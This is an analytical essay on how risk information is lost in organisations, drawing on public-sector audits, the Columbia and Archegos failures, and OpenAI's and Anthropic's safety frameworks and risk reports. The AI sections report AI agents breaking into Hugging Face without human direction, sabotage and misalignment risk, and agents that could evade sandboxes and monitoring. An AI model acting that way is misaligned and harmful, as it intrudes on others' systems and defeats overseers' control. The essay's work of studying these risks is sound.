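For their UN review, Kamioka and Cronin sent a questionnaire to all 28 bodies, and every one replied. They sent separate questionnaires to internal auditors, external auditors and audit committee chairs, and interviewed 102 people between September 2019 and February 2020. They didn't examine the organisations' risk registers, partly because some contents were sensitive, and they didn't rate how mature each organisation's ERM was. Their findings are therefore based mostly on what organisations and auditors told them.

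Canadian federal bodies publish their internal audits, and four are useful here: the Public Service Commission of Canada's *Audit of Risk Management Practices*, Health Canada's *Audit of Integrated Risk Management* (2022), the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Audit of Enterprise Risk Management* (2023) and the National Research Council of Canada's *Audit of integrated risk management* (2025). The Commission oversees hiring in the federal public service, and the Council runs government research centres.

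*Audit of the NRC's Implementation of the Enterprise Risk Management Process* (2021), by the Office of the Inspector General of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), compares the agency's practice with federal requirements.

| Organisation | Period covered | What the auditors used |
|---|---|---|
| Public Service Commission of Canada | April 2018 to September 2022 | 20 interviews, documents, and a sample of three projects and programmes |
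| Health Canada | April 2019 to December 2021 | Interviews, policies, committee agendas and a sample of branch plans |
| Public Health Agency of Canada | April 2019 to March 2022 | Interviews, policies and planning documents |
| National Research Council of Canada | April 2022 to July 2024 | Interviews, focus groups and documents, with a closer look at three research centres and two branches |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Report issued September 2021 | The agency's risk dashboard, its policies and managers' accounts |

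At Health Canada, the Public Health Agency and the National Research Council, the auditors deliberately didn't judge whether the risks, ratings or responses were right. This is common in process audits, and it means they could identify a missing register but not errors in an existing one.

### Risks that nobody recorded

On paper, the UN bodies do well on this point. Twenty-five of the 28 had an enterprise risk management (ERM) policy or framework, up from fewer than ten in the inspectors' 2010 review. Twenty-six recorded risks for the whole organisation, 24 for headquarters departments, and 25 for countries or projects.

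But people may not put their real worries in a register. Kamioka and Cronin report a gap between ERM and daily operations in "many" organisations in their summary and "most" in the body of the report. Many of the front-line staff they interviewed called ERM time-consuming, with too many requirements. People who feel that way will probably write only enough to satisfy whoever asked for the information.

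Health Canada had stopped requiring its branches to keep risk registers, and the auditors couldn't establish why. Branches that still identified risks mostly listed those already in the department's corporate risk profile and added little. The profile had hardly changed since the previous three-year cycle. The only notable addition was a risk about COVID-19, which the audit committee had proposed.

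Health Canada's method of updating its profile may help explain this. The planning office sent senior branch managers the previous year's profile and asked them to suggest new risks. People who start from an existing list tend to think of similar risks. If the branches then copy the profile into their own plans, leaders who compare the two will find that they match and may take this as confirmation. Teams should therefore list their own risks before reading the enterprise profile, just as leaders should write their list before reading the teams' registers.

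The Public Health Agency of Canada had a much better risk management process before the COVID-19 pandemic. It ran risk workshops, trained staff, used voting software to rate risks and had a committee dedicated to overseeing risk management. During the pandemic, the agency expanded and reorganised, and responsibility for enterprise risk management moved from one branch to another. The agency didn't update and approve its corporate risk profile in that period, and auditors found little evidence of formal registers or rating scales in its branches.

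Staff were still managing risks. The auditors found plans for staffing, IT and business continuity, but the teams responsible for them coordinated very little. This is a concern for other growing organisations because the process stopped working just when the agency was changing fastest and had the most new risks.

The Public Health Agency of Canada has since assigned its two types of risk to separate units. One manages enterprise risks, such as staffing, funding and IT capacity, and the other manages risks to the health of Canadians. The auditors describe this arrangement without criticising it, and public health risks were outside the scope of their audit. The split could cause problems because some risks are of both types. A shortage of epidemiologists, for example, is a staffing problem that becomes a public health risk during an outbreak. The agency's new policy sets out responsibilities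 for both types of risk, but the audit does not show whether the two units share enough information with each other.

Before the two health audits began, the Canadian government had dropped integrated risk management from its framework for assessing how well departments are managed. Auditors at both bodies thought this might have made managers less attentive to the subject. They didn't test the idea, and the pandemic is an equally good explanation.

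Surveys suggest that many organisations have no enterprise risk register. Security Magazine, covering risk management worldwide, reported that fewer than 50% of organisations keep an enterprise-level inventory of risks.

The longest-running American survey is run by North Carolina State University and the accountants' body AICPA. According to AICPA & CIMA's *Rising Risk Complexity Outpaces Organizations' Strategic Readiness* (2026), the 2026 edition surveyed 331 executives and board-level leaders. Only 30% called their organisation's risk oversight mature or robust, and 29% had formally stated their risk appetite as part of strategic planning. In the past five years, 74% had experienced a significant operational surprise.

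The Journal of Accountancy's *Risk response often doesn't match the threat or the opportunity* reports that the share with mature or robust oversight was 32% the year before. The fall since then is too small to mean anything, because a survey of 331 people could easily be off by five percentage points in either direction, even with a random sample. The figure for surprises is also hard to interpret, since even an organisation with an excellent register will have a surprise every few years.

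### Risks lost on the way up

The Public Service Commission of Canada named only three or four corporate risks each year. Auditors traced the number to the Commission's Departmental Plan, which had room for only that many. Staff then copied the same list into the internal business plan. In interviews with the auditors, senior managers raised other key risks that could affect the Commission's objectives but weren't on the list.

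Staff had also worded the risks on the short list for the public, often so broadly that it wasn't clear what might happen or why it would matter. Some entries were problems that had already occurred. Managers thought these were too important to drop, and the Commission had no other list to put them on, so each took up one of the four places for risks.

Managers could have proposed changes every quarter, but none of the Commission's sectors did in the four and a half years the audit covered. Most directors general and vice-presidents preferred to raise risks informally, with colleagues or their boss.

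The managers' preference for conversation has some merit, because it is faster than a form and people are often franker when nobody is taking notes. But a vice-president who hears about a risk this way can't tell whether other vice-presidents have heard about it too, and nobody will ask in six months whether it has got worse. The Public Service Commission of Canada also hadn't given anyone day-to-day responsibility for any corporate risk, so there was no obvious person to tell formally. It agreed to adopt an ERM framework with quarterly monitoring and named risk owners, which should help as long as the new list can include more than four risks.

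At the National Research Council, a central team collected the highest-rated risks from the research centres and branches once a year and compared them with the corporate risk profile. The auditors found that this missed risks that emerged during the year, which would wait six months on average for the next collection, and risks that many units had but each rated low. Anyone collecting only the highest-rated risks would similarly have missed the 2% chance of a $50,000 loss faced by the invented AI developer's product team.

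The Council updated its profile every quarter, but the updates came largely from senior executives and didn't draw on what people lower down had noticed. The process that did include input from the teams was infrequent.

None of the five research centres and branches in the sample had set a threshold for escalating risks, so each one's director general decided case by case. The Council's framework called for escalating risks rated "high" or "very high", but the auditors pointed out that it should also cover risks that a unit can't reduce by itself and risks that affect the whole system. The framework also called for a shared risk vocabulary, but the guidance staff received didn't contain one.

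The auditors found that seven research centres and branches had each built, or were looking for, a way to consolidate their health and safety records. Each presumably saw a local paperwork problem and missed that they shared a weakness in one of the Council's main safeguards against workplace accidents. They were also spending time on it separately.

Fear doesn't seem to have been the cause, since most people interviewed at the National Research Council of Canada thought employees felt comfortable raising concerns about risk. An open culture is valuable, but staff also need to know which concerns to pass on and to whom.

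Some UN bodies have a more definite process for escalating risks. The World Health Organization's online register automatically sends any risk that its owner grades "significant" or "severe" to the next level of authority, which has to verify it and act. At the UN Development Programme, a country office refers a risk it can't handle to its regional bureau. If the bureau can't resolve it, the risk goes to the chief risk officer or a risk committee, and finally to the head of the organisation. The chief risk officer told the inspectors that he had used this process to decide whether to help a Central American government import HIV drugs, given the purchasing and quality risks.

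These designs are sensible, but Kamioka and Cronin don't measure how many serious risks reach the enterprise register. Automatic escalation depends on the grade the owner gives a risk, so a risk the owner has underrated stays at team level.

Elsewhere in the UN, most organisations used only spreadsheets or simple software, and in 15 of the 28 the ERM system was not connected to any other system. Someone therefore has to copy information across by hand, usually alongside another job.

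Banks provide the best evidence on whether large organisations can combine risk information when they have to. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many banks couldn't quickly work out how much they stood to lose in total if a particular borrower or trading partner failed, because different departments held the figures in different systems. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, responded in 2013 with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, known as BCBS 239. Eleven of its 14 principles are for banks and three are for their supervisors. The principles require banks to produce accurate, complete and timely figures on risks across the whole group, including during a crisis.

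The world's most important banks had until January 2016 to comply with the Basel Committee's principles. The committee's November 2023 progress report covered 31 of these banks and found that two complied fully with all the principles. No principle had been fully implemented by all 31.

Only two of the 31 banks complied fully with every principle. That is a demanding standard, and a bank can fall short on one or two principles and still produce usable totals. Even so, these are rich organisations with large risk departments and supervisors who can penalise them, and they were more than seven years past the deadline. They also have the advantage that most of their risks are already measured in money. An organisation that has to combine "Medium" with "Amber" has less data than a bank, but it must also work out what the data mean.

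### Risks that arrived and changed nothing

One person in the UN review described collecting a great deal of information and escalating risks, and then asked, "what to do with them?" Kamioka and Cronin respond that the people requesting the information should explain what it is for, and that contributors should be able to see how leaders use it, which is good advice provided that leaders do use the information.

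At the National Research Council, the most senior committee discussed the corporate risk profile every quarter, and some members said the updates had led to meaningful conversations. The auditors read a sample of minutes from that committee and from the one that controls resources. Both committees often discussed the risks of individual projects, but the auditors did not find that either had explicitly considered the corporate profile in a decision or a request for money. The senior committee was also supposed to approve the profile every year but did so only once during the audit period.

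This finding is weaker than it looks, because an executive who read the profile in March may well remember it in May without mentioning it, and minutes rarely record the reasons for people's views. But the Council had no process for checking spending requests against the profile, so it was relying on executives to remember it.

Health Canada's auditors found no evidence that its Executive Committee had discussed the corporate risk profile at all, or had endorsed it after the annual review. The department's risk management policy had also been in draft since early 2021 without going to senior managers for approval.

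The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a more elaborate process for bringing risks to its leaders. Each of its business lines entered risks in a dashboard and rated their likelihood and impact as high, medium or low. Staff flagged risks that were high on both, affected the whole agency or were strategically important. A group of office directors chose among these, and an executive committee that met twice a year decided the final list.

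The inspector general's auditors asked for the agency's official risk profile but didn't receive one. Some staff thought the profile was the "heat map", a coloured chart of the top risks. Others thought it was the slides for the executive committee, or the committee's discussion, which nobody wrote up. The auditors used the dashboard instead and found that six of the seven components required in a risk profile were incomplete. The agency also had no written statement of its risk appetite, and managers gave inconsistent accounts of that appetite. Federal rules require a solid understanding of risk appetite, though not strictly a written statement.

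The NRC Office of the Inspector General treats this mainly as a failure to meet federal requirements. But if nobody records which risks the executives chose and what they decided to do, the business lines also can't find out what happened to the risks they reported.

The Public Service Commission's committees received quarterly updates on whether staff had completed the planned responses to each corporate risk, but nobody measured whether the responses had reduced the risk. Most of the directors general who discussed the subject said they didn't have enough information about this to make decisions.

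Risk reports can also lead to action. In 2019, internal auditors at the UN Industrial Development Organization compared their outstanding recommendations with those of the evaluation team, the external auditors and the UN inspectors, and discussed the findings with senior managers as they worked. The Executive Board then endorsed an action plan with deadlines and appointed a full-time senior official for risk management. The managers' involvement probably made the findings harder to ignore.

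#### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the launch of the space shuttle *Columbia*, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February the shuttle broke apart as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), in the first volume of its report, concluded that the foam had made a hole in the wing, and that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

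NASA knew that the shuttle's tank shed foam. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures, even though the original design requirements didn't allow the tank to shed debris that might damage the shuttle. The risk was in NASA's records, but managers had gradually come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter because the earlier shuttles had all come home safely.

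Engineers saw the strike on film the day after the launch. A team formed to assess the damage and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. The Board counted three requests for images, none of which produced any. One went through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command. The chair of the mission management team looked for someone with a formal requirement for the pictures but didn't ask the assessment team. She found no one and ended the effort.

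The team had to do its analysis without pictures. It concluded that the damage probably wouldn't endanger the shuttle, but was unsure about important parts of the calculation. A manager then gave the mission's leaders a brief oral summary that included the reassuring conclusion but very little of the doubt. The Board observed that explanations and supporting evidence tend to drop out as information moves up a hierarchy. Similarly, an executive who sees a likelihood of 2 in a register, without the team's notes, can't tell how the team arrived at it or how unsure the team was.

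The Board also found that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof, which requires engineers to show that a shuttle is safe to fly. Engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe before they could get pictures that might have provided the evidence.

At NASA, the engineers' uncertainty got lost on the way up, and a manager who received their request and could have granted it did not. The request was small compared with what was at stake. NASA's analysis for the Board found that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

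#### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was a private investment firm that used contracts with banks to make very large bets on the shares of a few companies. It collapsed in March 2021, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The bank had earned roughly $16 million from Archegos in 2020.

A committee of Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and the bank published the resulting *Report on Archegos Capital Management* in July 2021. The lawyers found no fraud by the bank's staff. They blamed a lack of escalation and failures in both the first line, which did business with Archegos, and the second line, which was supposed to challenge the first.

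Archegos went over its exposure limits by large amounts and stayed over them for months, and the bank's systems recorded this. A committee that oversaw risky clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again in early March 2021.

The bank's staff also wanted to move Archegos to terms under which its collateral would rise with the risk of its bets. Under the existing terms, the collateral was mostly fixed when Archegos made each bet, so it didn't keep up as the bets grew riskier. The bank had still not changed the terms when Archegos collapsed, because Archegos kept putting off the discussion and the bank let it.

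The information about Archegos reached people who could have insisted on more collateral, but it did not reach the bank's most senior executives in time. The committee may even have made things worse, because once a committee has discussed a risk and asked for progress, everyone involved can reasonably believe that someone is dealing with it. A date on which the bank would automatically stop accepting new bets from Archegos would have been more useful than a second discussion.

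### Which failure is most common

This table sorts the evidence by type of failure. "Partly" means that the evidence is indirect or comes from a few people's accounts.

| Case | Never recorded | Lost on the way up | Arrived, not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN bodies | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Public Service Commission of Canada | No evidence | Yes | Partly |
| Health Canada | Yes | No evidence | Partly |
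| Public Health Agency of Canada | Yes | Partly | No evidence |
| National Research Council of Canada | No evidence | Yes | Yes |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No evidence | No evidence | Partly |
| Large banks | No evidence | Yes | No evidence |
| *Columbia* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Archegos | No | Yes | Yes |

The most common failure was that risks were lost before they reached leaders, which clearly happened in six of the nine cases. For the UN bodies, this finding relies on their auditors, most of whom judged ERM to be "still developing, siloed or not fully integrated". Leaders clearly failed to act on risks reported to them in three cases, and teams clearly failed to record risks in two.

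The count probably understates how often nobody records a risk. Auditors can see that a branch has no register or that a known risk is missing from the corporate list, but a risk that nobody has thought of or written down is harder to find. Most of the auditors weren't looking for such risks, so a lack of evidence in the audits often means that nobody checked.

In both disasters, someone with the power to act had heard about the problem. Failing to act on known risks may therefore do more damage than lacking a register. The pattern may also result from how investigators work, because they start from the loss and trace warnings backwards, and there is usually one to find. Nobody convened a board to study how NASA handled the foam on missions that landed safely. If managers had received a hundred equally alarming requests that year and the others had all been groundless, refusing this one would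 look less foolish. It would probably still have been a mistake, since pictures cost so little.

Audits mostly test whether documents and meetings exist, so they can underrate an organisation that manages its risks well with poor paperwork. People at Health Canada and the Public Health Agency told the auditors that they considered risk intuitively in every decision. They may have been right, but the auditors could not confirm it because the branches had kept few records of risks, ratings or results. None of the audits compares losses at organisations with and without good registers.

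Internal auditors may also be slow to examine a process they helped create. In the UN review, 18 of the 22 internal audit offices that replied had given advice or practical help when their organisations introduced ERM, and some had helped prepare the registers. Only eight of the 22 had ever done an audit dedicated to ERM. Kamioka and Cronin list the earlier advisory role among the main reasons the others hadn't.

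## How frontier AI developers combine their teams' safety assessments

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish procedures for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release or to keep using. Some of their teams test what the model can do, while others build safeguards against misuse or protect the model from theft. Someone then has to combine their findings. OpenAI mainly does this for one model at a time. Anthropic used to as well, but since February 2026 it has also published regular reports on the risk from all its models together.

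### How OpenAI gets from test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only outcomes in which thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such outcomes and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
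| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

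OpenAI requires a model that reaches a High threshold to have suitable security during development and adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs adequate safeguards during development. OpenAI promises to halt development of such a model until it has specified those safeguards.

Crossing any one threshold is enough, so a weak result in biology can't offset a strong one in hacking. This avoids the main problem with averaging ratings. An earlier version of the framework also included low and medium levels, but OpenAI dropped them because they played no part in its decisions.

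To be on OpenAI's list, an ability has to pass five tests. It must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm, and that harm must be severe, impossible without advanced AI, and either immediate or irreversible. The measurement test is the most questionable, because an ability can pose a serious risk before anyone knows how to measure it. OpenAI puts some of these abilities in a separate group for further research, including a model's ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. OpenAI's agents showed this ability when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

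OpenAI's testers start with automated tests. For each one, they choose in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, since a determined attacker would try to do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use them.

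The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how people interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group considers the scores but isn't bound by them. It can decide that the model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, or it can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.

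A Capabilities Report, like the invented developer's entry EV-3, describes what a model can do but leaves out who would use the ability and what would stop them. OpenAI covers this in a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each one to the safeguards and security controls against it, and describes how well these work. The report must also assess the residual risk and mention any notable limits of the information. OpenAI considers malicious users and misaligned models separately, which makes sense because identity checks on customers won't stop a model that misbehaves on its own.

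OpenAI used to check its safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, but now calls that approach flawed, without explaining why. One problem is that a model could refuse every test question and still help an attacker who has found the right wording. OpenAI now sets a target for each safeguard and tests the safeguard directly. To test a system that monitors AI agents, for example, testers can act as a misbehaving agent and see how often the system catches them.

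The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. If so, it recommends release. Otherwise, it can ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

The group also considers how much risk other companies' models already create. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It has to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The reasoning is that a dangerous tool adds little danger if people can already get one elsewhere. This can be true of each company's decision and still understate the total risk, because small increases from several companies can add up to a large one.

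### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. That person can also decide without the group, so a slow review can't block a release. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group.

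OpenAI's board of directors can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions, but the company's framework doesn't require it to do so before a release. If the board reverses a decision a week after the release, OpenAI can withdraw the model from its own service but can't undo what people did with it in the meantime.

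Under the three lines model, the Safety Advisory Group is part of the second line. It can challenge the teams that build models, but it isn't independent of management. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because a risk owner needs the authority to act and nobody in management has more authority than the chief executive. However, the chief executive also has some of the strongest reasons to want a launch, and chooses the people who give the advice.

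OpenAI partly makes up for this by documenting the group's decisions and the reasons for them, and by letting employees ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, except where the information is too sensitive. A tester can therefore find out whether the group understood the results. Employees can also report possible breaches of the framework.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

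OpenAI's Astra model shows how the procedure works near a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It had concluded this the night before, from expert assessments and several days of test results. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

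"Cannot rule out" is a useful category because many tests are better at showing that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A model that can't break into an easy practice network almost certainly can't break into a bank, but a model that can might still be unable to break into a bank. As models improve, they pass all the easy tests, and for a period the company can't tell whether they have crossed the threshold. For Astra, this period lasted about three and a half weeks.

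OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This caution is probably right, because unnecessary safeguards waste money, but wrongly assuming that a model is below the threshold could leave a dangerous model without enough protection.

The process didn't go entirely as planned, though. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra had come close to such a threshold. OpenAI therefore had to work out what safeguards a Critical model needs when it already had a model that might need them. According to Constantin, the new monitoring alone adds about 20% to computing costs. That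 expense would have been easier to agree on before a particular launch depended on it.

There is also a dispute about who produces the evidence that the Safety Advisory Group relies on. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. If the people who assess the worst risks work for the managers of individual products, they may come under more pressure to report good results.

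### OpenAI's second framework and its security programme

In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says the new document applies the relevant parts of it.

The new framework has a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also adds manipulation of people, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out, and loss of human control over a model.

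But the lower bar may change few decisions. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for most of these risks. For hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, it describes the second and third tiers in nearly the same words as the High and Critical thresholds. A model just below the second tier might still help someone cause $1 billion of damage, and its tier wouldn't show this.

OpenAI says it will not release a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level. It doesn't give a figure for that level, so outsiders can't check whether a particular model exceeds it. It promises to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could make them unacceptable. A risk office would find those conditions very useful, because its early-warning indicators should monitor them.

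OpenAI also has a separate company-wide security programme, which protects models, training data and customers' data, and has its own outside audits. The Preparedness Framework calls for regular security assessments, with reports to leadership. Security findings can therefore reach executives directly or in the Safeguards Report on a particular model.

These routes can produce different assessments of the same weakness. Suppose the invented developer's security staff find a flaw in the isolation software. To them it is a single software flaw, but it also makes every Safeguards Report that lists the software as a safeguard wrong. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. To do this quickly, a company needs a list of the reports that depend on each safeguard, and neither of OpenAI's frameworks mentions one.

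OpenAI also divides responsibility between two legal entities. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't specify whether that board could stop a release in the EU if the chief executive had approved it. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes these decisions.

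### Why Anthropic moved to company-wide reports

Anthropic's earlier policy also relied on thresholds for individual models. If a model crossed the threshold for AI research ability, for example, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) states that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that by February 2026 crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and the assessments were more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic had already promised to report on the sabotage risk of every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks after publishing the report on Opus 4.6, it replaced the whole policy.

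Anthropic's current policy still has four capability thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for existing weapons and one for new ones. Another covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could do lasting damage through sabotage. The last covers AI that can automate research, though for now Anthropic applies it only to AI research.

Anthropic considers the research threshold crossed if a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if AI training normally becomes 9 times more effective in a year, counting both more computing power and better methods, it would have to become about 81 times more effective (9 times 9). This is much harder than doubling each researcher's output,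 since twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list is more demanding, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. This argument has some merit, but the arrangement means that Anthropic can find that a model has crossed a threshold, fall short of its own recommendations for the industry, and continue without breaking its policy.

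In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards in use fit together, and then assess the overall level of risk. It also has to give its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risk. This judgement depends on the whole situation rather than on any single test result.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows how such a judgement can combine evidence from different teams. Its section on sabotage identifies the relevant models and then sets out its argument as a series of claims. One claim covers what to expect before any testing, given Anthropic's experience with earlier models and the behaviour that training rewards. Another covers what the company found when it tested the models before release. Separating the claims makes the argument easier to challenge, because a reader who distrusts the tests can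 judge how much of the conclusion is supported without them.

Anthropic also updates its assessments of individual models between these reports, as in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing the update in April, Anthropic corrected it to make clear that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. An executive who read the first version could have trusted the monitoring more than the tests justified.

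In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests of a model hadn't used basic methods for getting the best out of it, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company says that it disclosed this in its internal report on the model's capabilities, and that it believed the risk of having seriously underestimated the model was low. The disclosure gave leaders who read the report a chance to disagree with that judgment.

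Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside the company's management and helps choose its board, receives regular briefings. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers.

### What changed between February and August 2026

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

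The rating for automated research seems to have risen too, from very low to low. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that it stayed at "low", but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the February report as arguing that the risk was very low. METR is the better source here because it reviewed that section in detail with access to unpublished material. It also found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, so part of the apparent rise could be a correction of an overconfident rating.

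A risk rating can rise even when nothing has gone wrong and the models haven't changed, because the company has become less sure of its argument that they are safe. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it isn't. When the company is 99% sure the argument is sound, the overall chance is about 1 in 50,000. If it later becomes only 90% sure, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 9,000, more than five times as high.

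Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, the company was less sure of its rating for automated research because its best tests had become saturated, meaning that the models now do too well on them for the tests to measure any further ability. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) also reports that the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous AI systems.

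Uncertainty is probably only part of the explanation. Benzinga adds that Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, and that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The threshold for sabotage depends partly on how heavily people rely on AI systems and how much access the systems have, so more use inside the company can increase the risk even if the models' capabilities and trustworthiness stay the same.

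#### Eleven months without a safeguard

According to The Next Web, the most serious disclosure in the August report was about a different risk. In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with classifiers, separate programs that block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the 133 million conversations that contractors had with the models. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap, and that it worsened its rating for existing types of chemical and biological weapons after finding it.

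This may have been less serious than the number of conversations makes it sound, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and Anthropic presumably knows who they are. The eleven months it took to notice are more worrying. Anthropic released and assessed both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in that time. The classifiers could have worked perfectly in every test without revealing the problem, because the contractors' conversations never went through them.

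The gap still existed when the February Risk Report came out, so looking at the whole company didn't immediately solve the problem either. A company-wide assessment can only cover the uses its writers know about. Before writing one, someone needs to list every way that people, including contractors, testers and staff, can reach a model, and check which safeguards apply to each.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi says he was sceptical of these reports at first but now welcomes them, because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it didn't have to. His approval depends on Anthropic not leaving out the worst. This seems fair, since a company that publishes its own failures deserves some credit, but readers can't tell what the report leaves out.

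### What a model-by-model rule can miss

Suppose the invented developer runs eight models and decides on each one separately. It requires each model's agents to have less than a 2% chance a year of entering another organisation's system without authorisation. Each of the eight has a 1.5% chance, so they all pass. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 11.4%, more than twice the board's limit of 5%. The developer has exceeded that limit while following its rule for individual models, and no one has had to approve the total risk.

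Growing use can cause the same problem with a single model. If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious breach on each task, its chance of causing one in a year is about 1% at 1,000 tasks. If it does 20,000 tasks the next year, the chance rises to about 18%, although the model hasn't changed.

OpenAI reassesses an existing model if a significant change in how people can use it, such as a major new feature, makes the old reports no longer reasonably applicable. But use can grow twentyfold over a year without a significant change on any one day. To catch that growth, the company would also need a limit on the number of tasks or a date for the next review.

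Safeguards that several models share are another weak point. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse existing ones. This is efficient, and a safeguard with a long record is often more reliable than a new one. But if eight models use the same monitoring system, a flaw in it affects all eight. Each model's report would describe the monitor correctly without showing how heavily the company's safety depended on it. This is why the invented developer gives its isolation software its own row, E-2.

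Different kinds of risk can also affect each other. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that a model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods might get around sandboxes and monitoring, weakening the company's ability to track and control every other risk. A company that adds up its hacking and biological risks as if they were unrelated would miss this effect.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could consider the combined risk from all of the company's models, because it sees the reports on every model. It is also responsible for recommending longer-term changes that will keep the risk from future models acceptable. But the Preparedness Framework's list of what the group should consider before a release includes the risk from other companies' models and omits the risk from OpenAI's other models. Adding this to the list would be a small change, and it would make the group responsible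 for assessing the total risk.

Checks before release can also come too late. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing. Anthropic's August report covered an internal model that the company does not plan to release, so a procedure that applied only to releases would never have assessed it. OpenAI's framework covers AI agents that only its own staff use, if they are a substantial advance.

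OpenAI has started to add earlier checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that a developer should have structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI would eventually like these to be full safety cases, the detailed arguments that aviation and nuclear companies use to show that something is safe, but it was still working on the rules. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

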